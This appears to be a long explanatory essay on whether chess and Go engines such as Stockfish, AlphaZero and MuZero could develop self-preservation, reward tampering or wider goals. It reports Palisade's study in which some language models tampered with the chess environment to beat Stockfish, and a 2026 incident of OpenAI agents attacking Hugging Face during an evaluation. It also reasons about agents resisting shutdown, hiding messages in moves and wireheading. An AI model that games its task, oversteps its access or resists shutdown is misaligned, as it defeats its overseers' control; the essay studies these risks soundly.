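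Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model has limits. The agent always finds the best plan, which would require near-omniscience in a realistic world. The agent is also not part of the universe it acts on, so self-preservation is awkward to represent in the model.

A chess engine is indifferent to the world outside the board, just as the agent is to region B. But the theorem does not apply to the engine, because none of its actions can take anything from that world. The engine is like an agent that can act only in region A, and such an agent scores 2 and leaves B alone.

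### A goal inside a search space

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post on the blog of REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, replies to Omohundro. It first objects that programs have no goals of their own, but accepts the word as a convenient way of describing algorithms. Its main objection is that programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the game of chess. The goal has no meaning outside that space, so it provides no basis for preferring a plan to steal computers over a plan to leave them alone. According to the post, more computing power would not help the program step outside the game, and the behaviour Omohundro predicts is impossible by definition.

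The blogger expects critics to reply that a program with a wider search space could find Omohundro's strategies, and agrees that it could. The blogger would not find it surprising if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants were taught chess and killed its opponent. But the blogger thinks this reply begs the question, because the wider search space already contains the dangerous actions.

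After this concession, little disagreement about chess remains. Omohundro and the blogger still disagree about whether the AI that people build will be like Omohundro's robot, which can act in the world, or the blogger's program, which can't. The blogger doubts that a completely general search space would be manageable or even make sense, but a program could affect its own power supply with a much less general one.

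The phrase "by definition" is also too strong, because it covers only what a program can plan. Training can reward effects that the program does not represent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful versions. The network evolved to request a move extremely far away at the start of the game. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include that point, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network's input was the board and included nothing about computer memory, but evolution kept the move because it won games.

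AlphaZero could not win a training game by crashing its opponent. The board had a fixed size, the rules of the game determined the winner, and the same program played both sides.

### What the engines' record refutes

Nobody has reported a chess engine that resisted being switched off, copied itself to another computer or tried to obtain more hardware. People routinely interrupt engines in the middle of a search. Stockfish has gained more than 900 Elo points since its first version without coming any closer to such behaviour. This counts against the idea that skill at reaching a goal is enough to produce Omohundro's drives.

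Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which he expected to develop through learning and self-improvement. The engines' record therefore shows that strength at chess is the wrong measure of power for his argument. Chess engines have never been able to represent their own shutdown and respond to it, so their record does not refute the argument for systems that can. For the same reason, decades of harmless chess programs are weak evidence that a system with wider abilities would be harmless.

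The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that a superintelligent machine would prevent people from switching it off because it "knows that it will fail" at its objective if they do. He compares hoping to just switch it off to hoping to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. AlphaGo lacked the knowledge that Russell's argument requires. No position in its search represented being switched off, so its operators could switch it off whenever they liked, even though hardly anyone could beat it at Go.

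### Four limits, lifted one at a time

Four limits keep a chess engine inside the game: it outputs only legal moves, it models only the board, its objective is the result of a single game, and it carries nothing over to the next. Ordinary engines have all four, so we can't tell from their record how much each one matters. We can get a better idea by imagining an engine with one limit removed at a time.

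#### Outputs

Suppose Stockfish could also send any command to its computer, but its model still contained only the board. To evaluate a command, the search would need a rule for what position it leads to. A programmer might specify that a command leaves the pieces where they are and passes the turn. Stockfish would then usually make a move instead, because a good move is worth more than a pass. But in some endgames, every legal move makes a player's position worse, so Stockfish would send a command in order to pass. Since the model would treat all commands alike, Stockfish might print a word or accidentally delete a file.

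An extra output is more useful to a program that can observe the output's effects. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presented a program that plays Nintendo games. According to Strange Loop's *Learnfun and Playfun*, it infers what winning means from a person's play, then searches for sequences of button presses that win the most. The blog post *Week 2* reports that it played Tetris badly but paused the game just before losing and never resumed it. Pausing is not a move in Tetris, but the program could press every button, including the pause button.

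People can also check a small set of outputs in advance. In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, the MIRI staff member argued that if there are only as many possible outputs as chess moves, or even thousands of times as many, developers can generate them all and see whether any could kill everyone. One person could read AlphaZero's 4,672 conceivable chess moves in a day, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-word texts. The staff member gave this difference as a key reason why general systems are hard to make safe.

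Such a check also depends on what receives the outputs. Someone checking the moves in the five-in-a-row competition would have needed to know how the opponents' programs stored the board. A program can also affect its computer without sending any output, because searching uses memory and processor time. A badly written search could crash other programs on the same machine, so engines normally work within a fixed memory limit.

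#### The model

Suppose Stockfish's model included the room, the owner and the power supply, but it could still only make legal moves and its goal still covered only the current game. It could then predict that the owner would switch it off. If it counted an unfinished game as a loss and predicted a shutdown in ten moves, it would choose a risky attack that might give mate in eight over a safe win in thirty. It might also choose moves that would confuse this particular opponent or keep the owner interested until the game ended.

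This would be a weak form of the self-protection Omohundro described, carried out only through chess moves. With 35 choices each time, 40 moves could also encode a message of about 205 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary text. But moves chosen to spell out a message would probably lose the game, and probably nobody would decode them.

#### The objective

The goal of Omohundro's robot is to win as many games as possible. Suppose Stockfish had this goal but kept its usual outputs and model, and could play only 600 moves in total. If it played safely and won every game in 40 moves, it would win 15 games. If it took more risks, finished every game in 30 moves and won 90 per cent of them, it would win 18 out of 20. It would therefore take more risks, but it still couldn't look for opponents or ask for more moves.

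The wording of an objective matters more when a system also lacks the other limits. Omohundro points out that a robot whose goal is to maximize its stored count of wins can increase the count without playing. Stockfish could not do this even with the same objective, because its own memory is not part of the positions it searches.

#### Memory between games

Wiener thought that a good player should study an opponent's earlier games instead of assuming perfect play. He gave the example of Admiral Nelson, who could be bold because he knew how inexperienced the enemy fleets were. An engine that remembered its games against one person could learn which mistakes that person tends to make and steer the game towards them. It would be more unpleasant to play against, but it would still only play chess.

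Evidence supports this case, because AlphaZero and MuZero carry information over from one game to the next during training. The program that beat KataGo did too, and it exploited KataGo's weakness using only legal moves.

#### Lifting two together

Changing the objective or adding memory would therefore mostly affect how an engine plays. Omohundro's robot becomes dangerous when both its model and its outputs extend beyond the game, because it can then predict that someone will unplug it and act to prevent that. Even if its only goal were to win the current game, it would have a reason to stay switched on until the end, or to cheat.

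### Language models told to win

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested systems with both of these wider abilities in early 2025. It told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. According to Morris, the models played Black and entered their moves through a program that accepts general computer commands. They could therefore output much more than legal moves, and their training had taught them about computers as well as chess. Palisade also gave them a place to write out their reasoning, where the researchers could read it.

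TIME reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. The other five models did not try on their own, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after the researchers prompted them.

The rates are approximate. Companies can change their models without telling users, and o1-preview tampered more often in early tests, which Palisade excluded because the rate later fell. Heavy demand for R1 during the study left it less time to think, so its measured rate may be too low. All these models are now old, and the task was almost impossible to complete fairly, so the study can't show how often a model would cheat in an ordinary game.

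Even so, the experiment helps distinguish which limits keep an engine inside the game. Some models tampered even though their task was only to win a single game, so a short-term objective did not prevent it. Stockfish was the strongest chess player in the experiment but had no means of tampering. A wider range of outputs made tampering possible, but OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini could send the same commands and never tried. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thinks OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards on those two models.

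It is less clear why the other two models tampered. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, suggests that training models to solve hard problems by trial and error makes them "relentless", but the study did not test this explanation. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This is close to Wiener's concern, because the instruction left out a condition that most people would take for granted.

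Palisade's researchers say such results are still far from a machine takeover, but they worry that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days while trying to get past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

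## Which limits remain when the model is learned

MuZero learns its model of the game, which lifts only one of the four limits on a chess engine, and only partly. Its outputs are still legal moves, its objective is still the result of one game, and after training it still carries nothing over from one game to the next.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) splits a game's rules into separate functions for the position after an action, the legal actions, the rewards and what each player can see. The table uses a similar split to compare AlphaZero and MuZero, both within the search and on the real board.

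| Part | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search | The real chess game, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Last 8 positions | Last 100 positions at the root, hidden states below it | Written program supplies the board |
| Consequences of a move | Written rules | Learned function g | Written rules |
| Legal actions | Written rules | Written rules at the root, learned priors below it | Written rules |
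| End of the game | Written rules | Search may continue; f should keep predicting the same result | Written rules |
| Reward | Written rules give the result | f predicts the result | Written rules give 1, 0 or −1 |
| Output | One legal move | One legal move | Written program plays it |

The last column is the same for both programs, so MuZero is as closely confined to chess as AlphaZero. If g wrongly learned that moving a rook to a2 always gives checkmate, MuZero would play a pointless but legal rook move, and the game would go on. Like Stockfish, MuZero would not change its move if its owner planned to unplug the computer, because the plan would not appear in any of the 100 positions.

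### A limit that depends on the data

AlphaZero's search tree can contain only chess positions, because its written rules turn one chess position into another. MuZero's hidden states need not describe a chess position, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say the program can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

Suppose a bug makes the program that runs the training games crash whenever a player promotes a pawn to a knight, and record a win for that player. The rules in AlphaZero's search don't contain this bug, so the search would continue from the position with the new knight. AlphaZero's network might still learn to value positions where such a promotion was close, because it learns from the same results. MuZero would learn the bug, because every knight promotion in its training games ended the game in a win, and its search would then plan for knight promotions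 as it plans for checkmates.

MuZero's model of chess would then include the effect of a software fault, but only as a kind of move that wins. What its search can consider therefore depends on what happened in the training games. Those games normally contain only chess, so the model does too, but the code does not guarantee this.

### Rules that nobody can read

A programmer can read AlphaZero's rules line by line and test each one. In MuZero, the rule about knight promotions would be spread across the weights of g and f, along with everything else the network learned.

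The decoder that Guei and colleagues trained to turn hidden states back into pictures offers only a limited check. Its pictures were worse for positions from early in training, which the finished program rarely reaches, and a fault could easily go unnoticed there. In Go, when the researchers gave the decoder less weight in training, it misplaced stones around a ko, where two captures could repeat forever. A decoder trained to draw boards also can't show what else a hidden state contains. It might draw the new knight perfectly without showing that the network predicts the game will end there.

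A program can also learn a model that people can read. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a description of a game and some sample play into Python code. The code determines the legal moves, the result of each move and when the game ends, and a tree search uses it as AlphaZero uses its written rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies this approach to noughts and crosses and Connect Four, refining the code until it correctly predicts the result of every tested move. In Connect Four, the code and a tree search together won 29–1 against the same language model choosing moves by itself. All the experiments in the paper cost about $2.

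MuZero's model is hard to check because its rules are stored as network weights. A machine-written program avoids that problem, but this approach works best when the rules are short enough to write down. Nobody could write a complete program for what happens when someone presses keys on a computer connected to the internet.

### One algorithm for many environments

Before AlphaZero can start on a new problem, someone has to write the rules, which determine what its search can contain. MuZero needs only observations, a list of actions and a reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop in which the program chooses an action and the environment returns the next state, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The environment could be a chess program, an Atari game or a whole computer.

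A MuZero trained on chess can't switch to another task by itself, because its network accepts chess positions and ranks chess moves. Oh points out that a new task needs a new reward, perhaps new states and actions, and training from scratch. But people don't have to work out what the actions do before the search begins, so they can apply the algorithm to an environment they don't fully understand.

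### A screen, a keyboard and a reward for winning

Suppose someone connects MuZero to an ordinary computer. Its input is the last 32 screens, as in Atari, and its actions are the 100 or so keys on the keyboard. Its reward is 1 whenever a chess website records a win for its account, and 0 otherwise.

At first the program would probably learn nothing. If entering a move takes five keystrokes, a random sequence of five has about a 1 in 500 million chance of being one of White's 20 legal first moves. At 15 keystrokes a second, the program would need about a year to make one legal move. MuZero failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason. The programmers could avoid this by starting with recordings of people playing on the site, which would give the program some wins to learn from.

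The model will include lost connections only if they occur in the recordings and detecting them improves the network's predictions. Suppose a connection warning appears in 1 per cent of games, the player loses all of those games, and players win half of the others. A network that doesn't use the warning does best by predicting a win probability of 0.495 every time. A network that uses it can predict 0 after a warning and 0.5 otherwise, which lowers the average squared error by about 0.0025.

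An opponent's mood would help less. Suppose half of all opponents type angry messages in the chat window, and players beat them 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for calm opponents. Noticing the anger lowers the error by only about 0.0006, a quarter as much as the connection warning, although angry messages appear in fifty times as many games. The network might need a great many games to learn this, and it could do so without any concept of anger, by linking certain words on the screen with more wins. The colour of an opponent's profile picture would probably not help at all, so training would not push the network to keep track of it.

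To plan around an event as well as predict it, the system needs data showing that some actions change the outcome. If players who pressed a certain key after a connection warning got back into the game and won half the time, the network would learn to give that key a value near 0.5, and the search would choose it. Similarly, if rude messages were often followed by wins, the search might favour them, because a reward for wins leaves out politeness. That omission does not matter in a board game without chat. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell sees very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside artificial environments such as a simulated chessboard.

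If someone switches the computer off, the recording stops, and the programmers have to decide how to label the unfinished game. If they count it as an ending with no further reward, the network learns to predict a value of 0 when a shutdown notice appears. The search would then favour any key that had made the notice go away in the recordings. If the programmers instead use the value the network would have predicted without the interruption, the notice need not lower the predicted value, and the search would not favour those keys for that reason. A simple form of the self-protection that Omohundro predicted could therefore depend on how programmers label interrupted games.

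The search would be unreliable for keys that rarely appear in the recordings, because MuZero's model is least accurate for unusual actions. This unreliability could prevent some harmful plans, but it could also lead the program to press a key whose effects the model had predicted wrongly.

### How far ahead MuZero looks

The discount limits how far ahead such plans can reach, and programmers still set it by hand. In chess it is 1, so a win counts in full however many moves away it is, and nothing after the end of the game counts. In Atari it is 0.997. If the program received one point at every future decision, the discounted total would be

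1 + 0.997 + 0.997² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333.

The whole future therefore carries as much weight as 333 undiscounted decisions. MuZero repeats each action for four frames, and Atari shows 60 frames a second, so 333 decisions take about 22 seconds. The weight falls gradually with time, so a point 22 seconds away still counts as 0.37 of a point, and a point a minute away as 0.07.

With these settings, a win would be worth about two trillionths of a point to the program with the keyboard at the start of a ten-minute game, because the end is 9,000 decisions away. The network could hardly learn such a small number. A plan to upset an opponent over several games would be worth even less.

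But this limit is easy to change. If the program pressed one key a second instead of 15, its 333 decisions would cover five and a half minutes. At the original speed, a discount of 0.9999 would extend the horizon to about 11 minutes. Someone who wanted the program to win more online games would have good reason to make one of these changes.

### Russell's more capable Go player

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that a sufficiently capable learner might discover the outside world even if it could see only a Go board. He starts from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. AI researchers call the machine equivalent "wireheading", taking control of the reward signal instead of earning the reward.

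Russell accepts that AlphaGo can't do this. Its world consists of the board's 361 points and doesn't include the computer it runs on or the code that decides who has won. He imagines AlphaGo++, a system closer to human-level AI. It would notice that the board doesn't explain what carries out its decisions or where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would work out how its computer operates and infer that other beings exist. It would try patterns of stones as messages to those beings and finally persuade them to reprogram its reward so that it always received +1.

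MuZero is a useful test of this argument because it learned its model of Go instead of receiving the rules. Its training rewards it only for predicting values and the moves its search will favor from the last eight positions, not for explaining where the board comes from. Knowing the rules and which moves are strong is enough to predict most of this. The network can also learn to predict the opponent's moves, since the opponent is the same program and the network trains on both sides' moves.

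MuZero chooses its moves partly at random during training, so the training games contain a faint trace of the computer's random number generator. In principle, a learner that worked out how the generator behaved could predict the games slightly better. But a choice among Go's 362 actions carries at most 8.5 bits of information, so eight moves carry at most 68 bits, and most of that reflects the quality of the moves. This is probably far too little to reconstruct the generator, let alone to infer that people exist.

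Sending messages through patterns of stones would be even harder. MuZero could learn that a pattern brings a reward only if the pattern had done so in training, where the written program decides every result. MuZero also assigns no value to anything after the current game ends, so a promise of +1 in every later game would not raise its estimate of any move.

Russell's argument requires a system that can form and test hypotheses about where its data come from, and he assumes that AlphaGo++ can do this. A defender of Russell could reply that a much more powerful learner might use general reasoning about causes, because such reasoning is often the best way to make predictions. That is plausible for a system with rich data, but Go positions contain little for such reasoning to explain, so a bigger MuZero with more training games would probably just play better Go.

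The argument is stronger for the program with the keyboard. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may conclude that the reward itself matters, rather than the state of the world it is meant to indicate. No observation can refute that conclusion. The difference has no effect on a Go board, where winning is the only way to get the reward, but a program with a keyboard might find another way.

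MuZero's search explicitly adds up predicted rewards and chooses actions accordingly. This weakens, in MuZero's case, some researchers' objection that rewards shape a network during training without necessarily becoming something it pursues. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a learning system has a reason to interfere with its reward, and how designers can remove that reason.

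In the online chess case, how the program can get its reward depends on where the reward comes from. If a script on the same computer reads the word "won" from the screen, the program could get its reward by typing that word in the right place. It could learn to do this by typing the word by chance and receiving a point, without knowing what a script is. If the reward comes from the website's own server, typing the word wouldn't work, and the program would have to win games or find a way to change the server's records.

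## Whether MuZero leads toward general agents

MuZero's method can be applied to many environments, but each trained MuZero works in only one. A general agent could pursue goals in many kinds of situations. Whether the method leads to such an agent depends on how well learned models work outside games and whether a better model can give a program broader goals.

### Learned models outside games

Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would lead to applications on real problems that have no perfect simulator. The best-documented attempt is in video compression, where a program called an encoder controls how much detail each frame keeps. In VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely, the encoder sets a number from 0 to 255 for every frame, and a lower number keeps more detail but takes more data. These choices affect each other, because data used on a quiet opening is no longer available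 for a busy ending. The encoder also builds later frames from earlier ones, so a blurred early frame can spoil those that follow. No explicit formula gives the result of these choices in advance.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to choose these numbers, using 200 simulations for each choice. The model learned to predict the search's choices and the final result, as in chess, but also measurements of the encoding. The researchers found these extra predictions crucial, so MuZero's usual training targets were not enough here.

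MuZero had to produce the best picture quality within a size limit. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a fixed scale of rewards would not suit them all. The reward instead depended on how each new attempt compared with MuZero's average record on the same video. If both were within the limit, the new attempt scored 1 for higher quality and −1 for lower quality. If either exceeded the limit, the one with the smaller excess won, regardless of quality.

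On 3,062 five-second video clips, MuZero needed an average of 4.72 per cent less data than the standard method for the same quality. A variant also rewarded for saving data needed 6.28 per cent less. The standard method exceeded the size limit in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 20 and 16 per cent for the two versions of MuZero. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4 per cent on part of YouTube's live traffic.

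Because an encoder has to work quickly, the program used no search in the tests on clips and took the network's first choice for each frame. As in most Atari games, the benefit of search came during training. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, described the project to Fortune (2022) as "one tiny step into the real world".

#### Exact optimisation

Many planning problems involve finding the cheapest solution in which some quantities are whole numbers. Suppose a delivery company's cheapest plan uses 2.5 lorries. Branch and bound splits the problem into one version with at most two lorries and another with at least three, and solves each. If the new solutions contain other fractions, it splits again, and it drops any branch that can't beat the best whole-number solution found so far. The order in which it splits the quantities can greatly change the number of branches.

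*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2025) adapted MuZero to choose the next quantity to split. Calculating the exact result of a split requires solving two more problems, which would be too slow inside a search. The paper's program, PlanB&B, instead predicts a hidden state for each new problem and whether that problem will need further splitting.

On problems of the size used in training, SCIP, a standard solver, took about 3.6 times as long with its usual splitting rule as with PlanB&B's network. On larger problems it took about 1.3 times as long, and a program trained to imitate an expert rule was faster than PlanB&B. These results come from the network alone, without simulations. In one type of problem, adding 50 simulations per choice cut the number of branches by about 20 per cent, and by about 50 per cent on larger problems of that type. But simulations take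 time, and on the larger problems the program was fastest with only nine per choice.

Bad predictions can slow PlanB&B down but can't make its answer wrong, because the solver still checks every branch and proves that the final solution is the best. Similarly, MuZero's model of chess can be wrong, but the actual game still follows the written rules.

#### Physical equipment

In December 2020 the US Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane with a program called ARTUµ on board. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, ARTUµ controlled the sensors and tactical navigation while a human pilot flew the aircraft, and it had trained on more than half a million simulated runs. An official quoted by The Washington Times (2020) said the Air Force had modified "μZero gaming algorithms" to build it. The flight shows that such a program can run on an aircraft, but the Air Force announced no comparison with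 a human operator or a simpler program, so it is unclear how much the learned model helped.

Researchers have done similar work on energy systems. *Online Scheduling of a Residential Microgrid via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) applies MuZero to a small local electricity network, training the model in advance and running a new search at each time step. *Demand response for residential building heating* (2023) combines AlphaZero's search with a learned model that has some physics built in. This model performed better than one without the physics. AlphaZero's network helped most when the program ran few simulations, and a plain tree search did equally well when it ran many.

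Most work on robots still takes place in simulation, where a program can practise without limit and the environment can be paused while the program chooses an action. EfficientZero V2, Wang and colleagues' program for continuous movements, reduces the delay this choice would cause on a real robot by using half as many search simulations as Sampled MuZero.

### Search with exact rules

Several of the best-known successes of this family follow AlphaZero in using an exact procedure, rather than a learned model of the world, to compute the result of each step.

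| Program | What it searches | What supplies the results | What it learned | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Ways to multiply two grids of numbers | Exact arithmetic | Which steps to try and how many remain | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1 |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Short programs, one processor instruction at a time | Running each program on test inputs | Which instructions to add, and how correct and fast the program will be | Faster sorting and hashing |
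| AlphaProof (2024) | Mathematical proofs, one step at a time | Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs | Which steps to try and how much remains to be proved | Three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) puts AlphaDev's gain at 70 per cent for sorting very short lists and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev's developers added the sorting programs to a standard library that millions of programmers use. Google DeepMind also tested AlphaZero on assigning work to computers in its data centres, where it reduced the share of underused hardware by up to 19 per cent.

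*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts AlphaZero to changing the connections in an electricity grid, and adds a state to its search tree only when the load on the grid passes a threshold. To find out which part is responsible for good control, it compares search guided by a learned value function, search guided by handwritten rules, and search with neither.

These programs show that AlphaZero's combination of search and learning works far beyond board games when the result of each step can be computed exactly, but they are not evidence that MuZero's learned models can do the same when results cannot be computed exactly.

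### One network for each task

DeepMind trained the original MuZero separately for each game, and Strang and colleagues trained PlanB&B separately for each type of problem. The video program had to handle videos it had never seen, but it always made the same kind of choice for the same kind of reward.

Later work has trained one network on several tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares a single program, ScaleZero, with 18 separately trained copies of UniZero, a transformer-based descendant of MuZero, on tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. ScaleZero had the better median score and beat the separate programs on several tasks, so sharing a network need not reduce performance much. But each task still had its own input network, and ScaleZero trained on all 18 tasks, which is different from carrying out a new task on request.

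Oh argues that a program with a model of the world can reuse it when its goal changes, because the world still works the same way. MuZero's model is poorly suited to this because it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the current reward, such as the lamp in the corridor described earlier. A new goal also tends to call for actions MuZero has rarely taken, and He and colleagues found that its model is least accurate for those.

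### The case that reward and experience are enough

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has long seen them as steps toward general intelligence. In 2020 he told the BBC that MuZero was the first system able to build "its own understanding of how the world works" and use it to plan (*DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*).

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave this view its most general form in *Reward is Enough*, which proposes that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Its main example is a squirrel whose one simple goal, avoiding hunger, requires it to recognise nuts, control its limbs, remember where it buried its food, plan for winter and perhaps mislead other squirrels that might steal from it. The paper also points out that AlphaZero learned many kinds of knowledge about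 Go, including openings and capturing tactics, by pursuing only the aim of winning.

The example shows why game engines have remained narrow. Go has no food to bury or thieves to mislead, so maximising reward requires only skill at the game. Whether a richer environment would produce a general agent in practice depends on how much experience the learner needs, and *Reward is Enough* gives no guarantee about that.

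In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argue that AI systems are using up what they can learn from human text, and that further progress will come mostly from systems that learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 computer-checkable proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through its own attempts.

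"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests how a general agent could get its goals. A user might ask to become fitter, and the system would turn this into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For planning, the paper proposes a model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including its rewards. This is close to MuZero's design, except that the reward would change to suit the user, while MuZero's stays fixed throughout training.

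### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a mathematical argument for the importance of models. They prove that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody designed it to use a model. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The agent sees the complete state of its environment.
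- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions.
- The agent receives its goal as an input and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n stages, where n is more than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

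In the proof, a questioner asks the agent to choose between two ways of achieving a goal. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent has to raise one arm and then press the button 100 times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most 20 times; if it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than 20 times. It should raise its right arm, because the second outcome is more likely. If the questioner repeats the test with thresholds of 21, 22 and so on, an ideal agent switches to its left arm at 30. The questioner can therefore work out the probability that the button opens the door from the agent's choices alone.

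An agent that sometimes fails gives less exact information. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals with 51 stages gives an estimate within about 0.105 of the truth. With 5,001 stages, the estimate is within about 0.0105. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, the possible error with 51 stages is about 0.0067, more than six times P, so a capable agent might still not know that the event can happen.

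Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on an agent in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last condition, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can choose perfectly among immediate outcomes without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that it needs no model.

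#### What this means for MuZero

If the theorem's conditions roughly hold for real agents, any general agent must learn a model, so training one explicitly, as MuZero does, seems sensible. But the theorem also suggests that MuZero's kind of model is too limited. An agent would have to know how the corridor's lamp behaves to achieve goals involving it, and value equivalence lets MuZero ignore the lamp.

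The converse does not follow, because a program can have an excellent model without being a general agent. Stockfish has a perfect model of how chess pieces move, but nobody can ask it to bring a knight to a8 and back while keeping all its pawns. It has no input for such a goal, and its evaluation only estimates who will win. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model may also fail because it plans badly. The theorem shows only that a successful agent's choices contain the information in a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

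The conditions are also strict. Chess breaks one of them within a single game, because captured pieces never come back, and real agents rarely meet the requirement to see the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that requirement. Goyal and Yadav reach a similar result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* for agents that can return to a starting point and try again. *World Models in Pieces* challenges the condition on success, finding that no single agent can be equally reliable at all possible goals in a complex environment. It proposes tests for the parts of the world that an agent does understand.

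### Whether learning can widen a goal

Even a perfect model might not give a program new goals. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that, for this reason, AlphaZero can't become a general agent, however much it learns. Like Dennett, they attribute beliefs and desires to a machine when this helps predict its behaviour, so a desire need not involve any feeling. On this view, an agent desires an outcome if it tends to do whatever it believes will bring that outcome about.

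They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. When the rabbit sees a salad, hunger produces a desire to eat it, and in other places it produces other desires. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce only further desires about the board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. From here the argument has four steps:

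1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Someone who thinks it is raining can look out of the window, but nothing outside can show them that they should want rain.
2. New desires therefore come from existing desires combined with beliefs, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire can't produce another that is more productive than itself.
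4. AlphaZero's desires concern only the board, so it can't become a general agent through its own learning.

Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent, but they deny that a specialised agent could become general by itself.

#### The argument with a learned model

The argument still holds for MuZero in chess. Its learned model predicts what moves lead to, but the program's aim is still to win the current game, and learning more about chess gives it no reason to do anything else.

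The program with a screen and keyboard, rewarded for wins on a chess website, is a harder case. Once it has learned from new recordings how to restore a lost connection, the reward for winning also guides what it does outside the chess game.

Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the desire for recorded wins was always productive and only needed to be combined with the right beliefs. They discuss a similar case, an imaginary machine called Iron Ore AI that aims to make iron from ore. People think it is specialised because it knows so little. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a machine by accident, but they leave a full argument for another occasion.

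This reply saves the argument but makes it much less reassuring. A programmer can see from AlphaZero's rules that its goals concern only a board. With a learned model, the range of behaviour a reward can direct depends on the training data, so a program may seem specialised only because its training data was narrow.

Jebari and Lundborg credit another objection to Linda Linsefors. A robot lawn mower acts in the real world, so it might learn that sticks get in its way and come to desire the removal of the tree that drops them. They answer that such machines have much narrower desires than people imagine. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, turns at a random angle when it bumps into something, but it doesn't try to clean the room.

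That answer is good for a machine with fixed reactions but weaker for one that searches. A lawn mower built like MuZero and rewarded for the area of grass it cut would choose available actions that its model predicted would lead to more cut grass. If its data showed that pushing sticks aside helped, it would push them aside. To remove the tree, it would also need suitable tools and some data about what happens when trees disappear.

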